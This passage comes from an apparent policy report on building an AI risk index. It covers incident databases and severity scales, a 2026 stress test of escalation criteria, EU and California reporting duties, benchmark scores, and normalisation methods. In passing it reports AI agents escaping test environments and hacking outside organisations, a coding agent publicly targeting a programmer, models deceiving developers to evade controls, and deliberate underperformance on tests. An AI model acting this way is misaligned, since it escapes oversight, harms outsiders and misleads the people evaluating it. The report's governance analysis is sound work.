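Severity ratings would fill the missing column in the invented table. The AIID used a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The framework separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Its levels describe how close a harm came to happening. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists severity and spread as future features. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports 214 incidents with a CSET classification, a small part of the database.

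The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* supplies the missing severity levels by using a language model to rate each AIID incident in 13 categories of harm, from Negligible (1) to Catastrophic (5). Ten categories come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Negligible also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. An earlier version of the tracker had only one incident above Negligible for direct environmental damage. This may be because people seldom report environmental damage as an AI incident, so the low count isn't reliable evidence that there is almost none.

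When an incident enters the monitor, the OECD's model assigns it a severity level based on three news articles. If a victim dies two weeks later, the original rating may well not change.

Little is known about how closely two raters would agree when classifying the same incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative writes that its model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it promises an article with the details. In *How is AI harming us?*, it also says that it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. Even if the comparison holds, it is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree. The AI Incident Database stores CSET's classifications separately for each annotator, including their own assessment of the harm level, so researchers could measure disagreement on those incidents. Disagreement matters most near a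 threshold. If level 4 triggers an inspection and two raters are split between 3 and 4, whether inspectors go depends on whose rating is used.

### The 2026 stress test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules for escalating incidents catch the ones they should. Most of the team belong to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme. They drew on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety to write a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

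1. **Causation.** Was AI a causal factor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing laws exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates without proof of harm.
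4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fit a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (Severe) or 5 (Catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

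The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, asking at each point what evidence would have been available, and then varied details such as the number of countries affected.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
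| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severity of the whole cluster |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severity of the whole cluster |
| Coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
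| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread, irreversibility |
| Russian-linked websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread, irreversibility |

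The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI role, such as the hacking campaign. The near-miss criterion was useful for Moltbook, where researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated 2 to 3, but the rating could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

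The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to assess. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot. Pooling the cases into clusters under criterion 4 solved this problem, and the pooled harm passed the severity test. But Gomez and colleagues report that neither cluster reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's written, quantified descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those up. It's hard to see how the clusters could have passed unless the assessors looked past the written levels and judged each one severe as a whole. That judgement seems sensible, but another team using the same scale could have discarded both clusters or only issued an alert.

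There is no rule for combining severity levels across categories, and they can't simply be added because, like vulnerability levels, they are ordinal. A regulator could decide that level 3 in three categories counts as level 4, and that decision would at least be open to challenge. Current practice uses only the highest level in any single category, so it treats a person who loses savings, health and reputation the same as one who loses only savings.

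The test is better evidence of where escalation rules fail than of how reliable they are. Its ten cases were chosen to cover different kinds of risk, so they cannot show how often the framework would fail in ordinary use. Two of the cases also overlap, since AIID record 968 belongs to both Russian cases. The team that wrote the criteria also judged whether the results were right, without an outside list of incidents that should escalate. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and suggest exercises with a wider range of participants.

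### Harms without a single event

Psychological harm from chatbots has no start date or single location. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning an ongoing, low-level harm spread over a large population. A rule written for events handles it badly. A trigger based on spread would always be on, because this kind of harm always crosses borders, and inspectors would learn to ignore it. If the rule never fires, the harm goes unnoticed.

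Their proposal, tolerance-based monitoring, comes from finance. Payment firms expect some fraud, compare their losses with a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Regulators and developers would first agree on definitions so that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic could be compared. Developers would then have to monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set the thresholds, such as a spike above the baseline or a sustained increase over several months.

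This would suit an index only where the numbers are large. If incidents rise by 40 percent in the invented example, medical triage goes from 10 to 14, which could easily be chance, since independent events averaging 10 a year typically vary by about 3. Companion chatbots go from 400 to 560, an increase of 160, when chance would account for about 20. Gomez and colleagues concede that AI incident records are still too sparse for reliable baselines, and that developers hold most of the high-volume data.

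A baseline also makes the existing level of harm look normal. If half a million people show signs of a mental health crisis every week, a monitor that looks only for change will never raise an alarm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, say that someone must define which baselines are acceptable. That means deciding how much harm to tolerate, which is not a statistical question. An index would need separate columns for the level of harm and its change.

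### What the law requires companies to report

Reports from companies could reveal events that journalists never hear about. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe systems through which companies, users and victims report incidents to the institutions that oversee AI products. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers see most of the early warning signs and have the least incentive to report them. A company that wants a low risk score has one more reason not to report.

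The EU and California have written such duties into law. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The comparison below follows Gomez and colleagues' reading of the two laws as of April 2026 and adds the legal definitions.

| | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones |
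| Harm that counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Injury or death after theft of model weights or loss of control; a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Trigger without confirmed harm | None, except partly for fundamental rights | A model deceives its developer to get around controls |
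| Pooling of related incidents | No working rule | None |

The EU's definition is broad but hard to apply. It sets no measurable threshold for "serious harm to a person's health", and a developer would have to work out which of many EU laws protect fundamental rights before it could recognise a breach. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users, which falls below both catastrophe thresholds. EU financial regulation sets more moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours, and requires firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

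According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor, the European Commission is preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Under SB 53, such a hack counts as an incident only if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe, or involves the model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

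Mandatory reports would also distort the incident column. Hiring software is on the EU's high-risk list, so discrimination by it could produce reports. Companion chatbots are only on the Commission's watch list, and a user's suicide might produce no report unless the chatbot's provider also supplied one of the most powerful general-purpose models. If a regulator replaced press-based counts with mandatory reports, the use with the most incidents in the invented table could fall close to zero. The reports would also miss some of what the press finds. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every developer would have missed them. A regulator would do better to keep the two kinds of record in separate columns and, as OEHHA does with missing data, leave the value blank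 for a use with no reporting duty.

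## Capability tests, exposure and vulnerability as indicators

An incident record exists only after something has gone wrong and somebody has written it down. A regulator that wants to act earlier needs the capability, exposure and vulnerability columns of the invented table. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by experts convened by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses tests as evidence of dangerous capabilities, incident records as evidence of actual harm, and expert judgement for long-term or very severe risks.

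### What a test score measures

In a capability test, a tester gives a model a fixed set of tasks and records the share it completes. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine such tests into one index of general ability, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of the tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 jobs that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. The model tries each job three times, and automatic checks determine whether it succeeded. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1 percent, according to Artificial Analysis.

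That figure is not a probability of harm. Before a cyberattack hurts anyone, somebody has to attempt it, get the model to cooperate, and find a target whose defences fail. With fictional numbers, the yearly count of successful attacks might be:

H = A × g × c × d

The number of successful attacks can be estimated as A × g × c × d, where A is the number of attempts, g the share that get past the model's safeguards, c the model's success rate on an undefended target, and d the share of targets with weak defences. With 10,000 attempts, g = 0.05, c = 0.6 and d = 0.1, there are 30 successful attacks. Raising c to 0.9 increases this to 45, while keeping c at 0.6 and multiplying attempts by ten increases it to 300. A capability test measures only c, although a better model would probably also attract more attempts and defeat more defences.

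Test results illustrate the gap between c and d. The World Internet Conference report cites results in which models with explicit instructions and network access carried out multistep attacks on their own, on practice networks without active defences. It also cites OpenAI's July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 as evidence that models could not yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target. But the same report mentions models that left their test environments and affected real systems, so real systems can be poorly defended too.

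Most of the tests in Artificial Analysis's index count success on the first attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20 percent of them has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a score of 20 could understate the danger. The first-attempt rate is the right measure for a patient who asks a triage program about chest pain, because he may act on the only answer he gets.

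The invented table's capability column, where coding agents score 90 and medical triage 60, also has a flaw, because a higher score may not mean more risk for both uses. For coding agents it plausibly does, since the skill that finds security holes in software helps attackers as well as defenders. If the triage score measures how well the program recognises a heart attack, a higher score means less risk. The builder could reverse the scale for triage, or restrict the column to dangerous tasks and leave it blank for uses that have none. Which model's score a use should get also depends on whether the harm comes from deliberate misuse or from mistakes. For misuse, the best available model is the relevant one, because attackers choose their tools. For mistakes, it is the model inside the product, which may be older and cheaper.

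### Tools, prompting, effort and safeguards

The same model can get quite different results depending on how testers set it up. A model that can run commands may carry out an attack that it could otherwise only describe. The World Internet Conference report notes that testers can miss risks if they evaluate a model alone instead of as an agent connected to tools. Testers also decide how long an agent may work. Artificial Analysis allows 50 turns, or rounds of acting and reading the result, in one office automation test and 500 in a test built around long consulting projects. In a third test, which covers professional work, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the limit from 100 to 250 turns to allow for longer tasks.

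The company prompts every model with clear instructions and no worked examples. These identical conditions make the comparison fair, but they are not designed to show the most a model can do. A criminal with a month to work on the prompt would refine the instructions and add examples. A regulator interested in the worst case therefore needs testers who try hard to get the best result from each model, even if that makes the models less comparable.

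Effort is the amount of computation a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels, each with its own score and cost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis September index at their highest settings, but the average task cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator that tests a model at a cheap setting will underestimate what it can do for a customer who pays for a higher one.

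Scores also depend on small decisions about marking. On the office automation test, GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5 percent if it gets partial credit for the objectives it completes and zero for any task in which it breaks a rule. It completes every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 percent of tasks. The lower figure is probably more informative for an automated payroll system.

Safeguards make capability tests harder to score. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can pass a flagged question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it, this happened in about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators who did not turn on this fallback got a refusal instead and had to decide whether to mark it as a failure. A refusal on a question about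 dangerous biology shows how the product behaves but does not measure what the model knows.

A regulator should want a model's test scores both with safeguards, to see what an ordinary customer can do, and without them, to see what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its protections. Only the developer can easily provide the scores without safeguards. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, but Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public and independent evaluators could not test it. Developers may also have reasons to inflate some results or deliberately keep others low.

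### Tests that stop telling models apart

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score was 2 percent until OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026. Forecasts can also be too low for tests that bear directly on risk. In 2025 the best result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, beat the median forecast by 20 points.

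At 94 percent, even a far better model can gain only six more points. Educational testers have long had a formula for this, from a branch of statistics called item response theory. In a simple version, the expected share of correct answers is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(C − D)</sup>)

C is the ability of the test taker and D is the difficulty of the test. When the two are equal, the score is 50 percent. Two more units of ability raise it to 88 percent. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98 percent, and two further units add only about 1.5 points. At that level, a badly worded question or a marking error can easily outweigh a real difference in ability. Testers call such a test saturated. If the capability column of an index uses a saturated test, it will either show all leading models as equal or rank them by noise.

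Even in the middle of the scale, equal gains in points need not be equal gains in ability. Todd says that when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that capability has no natural unit, so every scale's intervals depend on modelling assumptions. If that is right, a regulator can defend a ranking of two models much more easily than an estimate of the distance between them.

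A saturated test of a dangerous task is still useful. If it shows that every leading model can do something a developer once treated as a warning sign, the regulator needs to know what safeguards are in place more than it needs a finer score. The World Internet Conference report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and testing for them before release, at least where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

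### Indices that replace their tests

Organisations that publish general capability indices deal with saturation by switching to harder tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI progress as outpacing the evaluations built to measure it. Artificial Analysis overhauled its index in January 2026, which lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. By October, the company had dropped six of the ten tests in the January version and kept the other four only in revised or replacement versions. It issued eight versions of the index between June and November.

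Scores for one model, Claude Fable 5, show the effect:

| Index version | Date | Claude Fable 5 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | June 9, 2026 | 64.9 | |
| 4.1 | June 16, 2026 | 60 | One saturated test removed, three upgraded, new weights |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 50 | Another saturated test removed, harder programming tasks and new office tasks added, new weights |

A fixed cutoff only makes sense if the version of the index is fixed too. If a regulator had decided in early June to inspect every model scoring above 60, Fable 5 would have qualified on June 9, narrowly missed the cutoff a week later, and been far below it by September, even though it had not become any less capable. By then, newer models had also overtaken it.

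Keeping an index stable can also leave its tests outdated. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back changes to keep its index steady through several large model launches, then decided in September that the tests were falling too far behind. It also wanted to give more weight to private tests, whose questions or answers developers cannot see in advance. It raised their share of the index from 20 to 40 percent that month, and then to 45.

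Scores within one version remain comparable as long as the tester reruns older models on the new tests, which requires those models to be available. Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable in mid-June, a week after its launch, and a developer can withdraw a model permanently. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that Artificial Analysis freezes one rating in its official total while the published version of that rating can keep changing, so anyone who recalculates the total from the published parts may get a different number.

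Epoch AI takes a different approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. The method resembles the formula above, and schools use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. If model 1 took tests X and Y, and model 2 took Y and Z, their results on Y make it possible to compare the two models and the difficulty of X and Z. The index can therefore drop an old test and still compare new models with earlier ones.

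An index of general capability suits a regulator that wants to follow change over several years, but it has weaknesses. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test designers write new tests with current models in mind, so a jump in the index could reflect the choice of tests as well as real progress. Also, even a well-made index doesn't single out the abilities that matter most for risk, such as helping someone build a weapon.

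### Three ways to measure exposure

Exposure is harder to measure than it looks. A regulator could use the number of users, the share of work that people do with AI, or the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. These figures come from different sources and can give different results.

Companies have user counts, and a regulator with the power to demand information can get them within weeks. Outsiders can infer some counts from published figures. For example, OpenAI gave both the number and the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of a mental health crisis, which together imply a total of over 700 million weekly users. User counts go out of date quickly, since a popular product can gain millions of users in a few months.

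A user count works as a measure of exposure for companion chatbots, because the people who use them are also the people they might harm. It doesn't work for hiring software, because the users are recruiters and the people exposed are applicants. To count applicants, the regulator would have to ask the vendor which employers bought the software, then ask those employers how many people applied. Even then, someone who applied to ten of them could be counted ten times.

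People also use some products more often than others. In the invented example, hiring software reaches 50 million people and companion chatbots 40 million. If each applicant goes through the software three times a year and each chatbot user has 150 conversations, hiring software accounts for 150 million uses and chatbots for 6 billion. Chatbots aren't necessarily forty times as risky, since one unfair rejection may matter more than a hundred idle conversations. But the builder has to say whether the exposure column counts people or uses.

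**Share of tasks done with AI.** Todd estimates that people did 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI assistance at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. A statistics office could collect this figure by survey, without help from AI companies. Todd forecasts 12 percent for 2027. If that is about right, a two-year-old figure would be roughly half the real level. The measure gives some indication of how intensively people use AI, and a breakdown by sector would help a regulator choose between sectors such as insurance and construction. It can't rank individual products, and it leaves out AI use outside work, including most conversations with companion chatbots.

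**Occupational exposure scores** are researchers' ratings of how many of a job's tasks AI could do. Anyone can use the published scores, but they don't measure how much workers use AI, and they go out of date as models improve. They suit a regulator concerned about jobs but are of little use for assessing harm from wrong medical advice.

The World Internet Conference report cites Bank of Korea research that measures industries' exposure to AI. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The Bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in hiring. But if AI did contribute, an exposure score would not have predicted which age group would lose jobs.

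### What makes people or sectors vulnerable

Vulnerability covers several different problems. A person may be easily hurt, a sector may be unable to work when its AI fails, or people who are hurt may have no way to get redress.

Personal susceptibility depends on age, health, money and circumstances. Evidence on it is thin and easy to overinterpret. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, which the World Internet Conference report cites, students with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in practice. In later exams without the tutor, they scored about 17 percent lower than students who had not used AI. This is good evidence that such a tool can harm teenagers' learning, but it doesn't show that teenagers are more susceptible than adults, because the experiment did not include adults.

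Dependence is a property of organisations. A hospital whose nurses still triage by hand can switch off a faulty program, while one that has cut those posts may have to keep using it. In finance, a few companies supply the specialised chips, cloud services and models, according to a 2025 Financial Stability Board report cited in the World Internet Conference report. Many banks could therefore lose the same service on the same day, and counting each bank's customers separately would miss this shared risk. Financial supervisors are well placed to ask banks which suppliers they use and how long they could manage without them.

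Recourse means a person's chance of finding out that a system made a mistake, contesting the decision and getting compensation. An applicant whose wrongful rejection is corrected within a week loses much less than one whose rejection stands. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, that other dangerous industries close the gap between those who cause harm and those who bear it with binding standards, enforcement and liability. For AI these are new or absent, which leaves vulnerable people with little recourse. A regulator can check much of this by reading the law and companies' complaints procedures, and the findings change slowly.

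Current scales make it hard to identify particular groups of people, such as children. Saeri and colleagues asked for vulnerability ratings for seven roles, such as developer, user and "affected stakeholder", and for 14 sectors, but not for any age group. A fourteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night is therefore in the same category, AI user, as an accountant who uses one to check a spreadsheet. Education is one of the sectors, but it does not cover children's use of companion chatbots at home. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a category for child sexual exploitation, but it does not show how many victims of other harms were children. People with mental illness, debts or a poor command of the language are just as hard to identify with these scales.

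California can do better because it has health and census data for every neighbourhood. An AI regulator would need companies' data on their users' ages, and many companies know little beyond what users typed when signing up. Still, an estimated share of users under 18 would be more informative to an inspector than a rating of 4 out of 5. Multiplying that share by the total number of users also gives an estimate of the number of children, which doesn't fall when more adults join, as an average rating would.

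### Counting exposure twice

Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together. Exposure is how far an actor interacts with AI systems or depends on them, and sensitivity is how badly the actor would be harmed if the danger became real. As a result, sectors with little AI, such as hotels and restaurants, got low ratings. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a public display of the ratings, treats vulnerability and exposure as equivalent. It invites readers to compare the bars for responsibility and vulnerability "to see whether responsibility and exposure align".

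The definition suits the survey's own question, which was where harm is likely to land. It causes trouble when someone puts the ratings into an index that already has a column for exposure. Let E be exposure and S sensitivity, both from 1 to 5, and suppose that a vulnerability rating is the average of the two. An index that gives equal weight to exposure and vulnerability then works out as:

½E + ½(½E + ½S) = ¾E + ¼S

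If vulnerability is the equal average of exposure and sensitivity, an index that gives exposure and vulnerability equal weights gives exposure three times the influence of sensitivity. Multiplying the indicators also counts exposure twice. If vulnerability is exposure times sensitivity (E × S), then exposure times vulnerability is E² × S, and twice as many users would quadruple the score.

This can change the order of the list. In the invented example, give one point of exposure for every 10 million people, so that companion chatbots get 4 and hiring software 5. Their vulnerability levels of 5 and 3 describe only how badly people would be hurt, so they can serve as sensitivity. (Averaging ordinal levels is itself questionable.)

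| AI use | Exposure | Sensitivity | Each counted once | Exposure counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Hiring software | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Chatbots rank first when each quantity counts once, but hiring software ranks first when exposure counts twice. This double counting would be harder to spot in practice, because experts who give a single rating combine the two quantities in their heads, each expert using different weights, and nobody can subtract the exposure afterwards.

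To avoid double counting, raters can be asked a narrower question from the start, which is how badly a person the system already reaches would be hurt if it failed them. This corresponds to the sensitivity half of Saeri and colleagues' definition. A high correlation between the exposure and vulnerability columns is a reason to check the rating instructions, but it doesn't prove double counting, because products that reach many people may also reach many vulnerable ones. Some overlap may be unavoidable. For example, California counts asthma as a sign of a sensitive population, and dirty air, which the other half of its index measures, makes asthma worse.

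The table sets out the signals from incident records onwards. The delays are rough estimates.

| Signal | Unit | Source | Delay | Blind spot | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident records | Events per year | Press reports, submissions | Days to years | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Database editors, indirectly the press |
| Mandatory incident reports | Reports per year | Companies with a legal duty | Depends on the legal deadline | Events outside the legal definition | Companies, then the regulator |
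| Capability tests | Share of tasks completed | Independent testers, developers, the regulator | Days after release, or none with early access | Whether anyone will use the ability to do harm | Testers, but developers control access without safeguards |
| User counts | People per week or month | Companies | Weeks | People subject to a system they do not use | Companies |
| Share of tasks done with AI | Percent of work tasks | Surveys | Months to a year | Individual products, use outside work | Survey organisations |
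| Occupational exposure | Score per job or industry | Researchers' ratings of tasks | A year or more | Whether employers really use AI | Researchers |
| Personal susceptibility | Share of users in a group, such as under 18 | Companies' user data, health studies | Months to years | Users who give a false age or hide an illness | Companies, health researchers |
| Sector dependence | Time a service can run without its AI | Firms' answers to supervisors | Up to a year | Suppliers that many firms share indirectly | Firms and their supervisors |
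| Lack of recourse | Share of contested decisions that people can get reviewed | Laws, complaints records | Months to years | People who never learn that software was involved | Complaints bodies, courts, companies |

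## Putting indicators on a common scale and weighting them

Adding the columns of the invented table gives companion chatbots 485 points (400 + 40 + 40 + 5) and hiring software 123. This order depends on counting exposed people in millions. If they were counted in thousands, hiring software would lead by 50,073 points to 40,445. To stop the choice of unit from deciding the ranking, a builder converts every indicator to a common scale, a step called normalisation. The builder then decides how much weight each indicator gets.

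### Four scales

Index builders mostly use four methods. In the formulas, x is the value of one AI use on one indicator, and n is the number of uses in the table.

| Method | Formula | Extreme values | Zeros | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | One extreme value squeezes all the others together | Score 0 if zero is the lowest value | Fails when the lowest or highest value changes, unless the builder keeps the old ones |
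| Z-score | (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation | An extreme value gets a very high score in a large table | No special place; usually a negative score | Needs the mean and standard deviation of a fixed base year |
| Percentile rank | Uses with a lower value ÷ (n − 1) | No effect beyond the rank | All zeros tie at 0, and the next value can land far above them | Shows only relative position |
| Distance to a reference | x ÷ r, where r is a fixed value such as a target | An extreme value keeps its full size | Score 0 | Works as long as r stays the same |

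The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. It grows when one value is extreme, which limits the z-score in a small table. With four uses, no z-score can exceed 1.73, so chatbots would get about 1.73 for incidents whether they had 400 or 4,000. In a table of 100 uses, a single extreme count could score almost 10 and determine the total.

Zeros are the biggest problem for percentile ranks. Suppose an index covers 100 AI uses and 60 of them have no recorded incidents. A use with a single incident would outrank 60 of the 99 others and score 0.61, so one press report would move it more than halfway up the scale. California avoids this jump by ranking only the neighbourhoods that have a given pollution source.

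Min–max scores can mislead when compared over time. Suppose chatbot makers cut their recorded incidents from 400 to 200 and nothing else changes. Chatbots still have the highest count, so their score stays at 1, while the score of hiring software rises from 0.08 to 0.16 even though it still has 40 incidents. The OECD describes a remedy, which is to keep using the lowest and highest values from a base year. Chatbots would then fall to 0.49 and hiring software would stay at 0.08. Later values could score above 1, but this is a problem only if every score is expected to fit the scale.

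Dividing by a fixed reference makes changes over time easiest to read. If a regulator sets the reference at 100 incidents a year, chatbots go from 4 to 2, and every use could in principle fall below 1 if AI became safer. None of the relative methods allows that, because some use always has the highest value. But the regulator has to defend the figure of 100, and the method needs a scale with a true zero, because otherwise the result depends on where the numbering starts. Medical triage has a vulnerability level of 4 out of 5, which gives 0.8 if the reference is the top level. If the builder had numbered the same five levels from 0 to 4, triage would get 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Min–max scaling gives 0.67 either way. The OECD gives a similar example with temperature, in which a country's index rises very slightly over a year if the builder uses Celsius and falls if the builder uses Fahrenheit.

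### Why triage and hiring software change places

With min–max scaling and equal weights, the invented example comes out like this:

| AI use | Incidents | Capability | Exposure | Vulnerability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Medical triage | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Hiring software | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Coding agents | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

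With percentile ranks, the four scores in each column are always 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1:

| AI use | Incidents | Capability | Exposure | Vulnerability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Hiring software | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Medical triage | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Coding agents | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

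Chatbots rank first and coding agents last in both tables, but triage and hiring software swap places because of the incident column. Hiring software has four times as many incidents as triage, but min–max scaling gives it only 0.08 for incidents, because the chatbots' 400 sets the top of the scale and leaves 10, 20 and 40 all near zero. If chatbots had recorded fewer than 100 incidents, hiring software would have ranked above triage under min–max scaling too, so the order of these two products depends on the count for a third.

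Ranks have the opposite fault. They treat the gap between 10 and 20 incidents as equal to the gap between 40 and 400. That is acceptable if you distrust the distances in the data, as California's scientists do, and counts drawn from press reports deserve some distrust. Still, it is hard to believe that 360 extra incidents matter no more than 10 extra ones. Z-scores produce the same order as min–max scaling (0.73 for chatbots, −0.04 for triage, −0.21 for hiring software and −0.48 for coding agents).

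Index builders often deal with extreme values before they normalise. *COIN Tool (beta version)* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017), a spreadsheet guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, flags an indicator when its skewness is above 2 and its kurtosis above 3.5. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of values is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from a few extremes. The test works for the long country tables it was meant for, but in a table of four rows the skewness cannot exceed 2, however extreme one value is. The invented incident column has a skewness of 1.97, so the test does not flag it.

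If an indicator fails the test because of a few values, Saisana and colleagues winsorize it, which means lowering each extreme value to the next highest one. In the example, this would cut the chatbots' count from 400 to 40. Hiring software would then get the same incident score as chatbots, and its average would rise from 0.35 to 0.58. A regulator looking for harm would lose the most important number in the table. Winsorizing may be right for data such as school enrolment, where an extreme value could be an error or an oddity of no interest.

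A logarithm is gentler. It counts ratios instead of differences, so that going from 10 to 40 incidents adds about as much as going from 100 to 400. Mushkani (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, uses one in the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI developers on how far the people their systems affect can influence them. The formula for a count c is:

s = min(1, log(1 + c) ÷ log(1 + c<sub>ref</sub>))

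c<sub>ref</sub> is the 95th percentile of the counts, and any count above it gets the maximum score of 1. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The builder fixes c<sub>ref</sub> for each release of the index.

Adding 1 to the invented incident counts, taking logarithms, and then applying min–max scaling gives hiring software 0.425 and triage 0.417. This is probably the fairest comparison of the two. The scores are nearly equal, so an inspector should not read anything into which one ranks second.

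### Missing values

Real tables have missing values, and a spreadsheet can fill them in without anyone noticing. Saisana and colleagues warn that Excel treats blank cells as zeros. If nobody had collected the chatbots' incident count and the spreadsheet read the blank as 0, chatbots would fall from first place in the min–max ranking to a tie with triage at 0.48, behind hiring software at 0.58.

A builder who notices a missing value has several options. Deleting the row removes the product from the list, which is the worst outcome for a regulator. Filling the cell with an average, or with a prediction from the other columns, keeps the product in but makes a guess look like a measurement. Multiple imputation fills the cell several times with different plausible values, and the spread of the results shows how much the index depends on the guess. The OECD prefers it to a single guess for this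 reason. In their usual forms, though, none of these methods corrects for companies that selectively withhold bad values.

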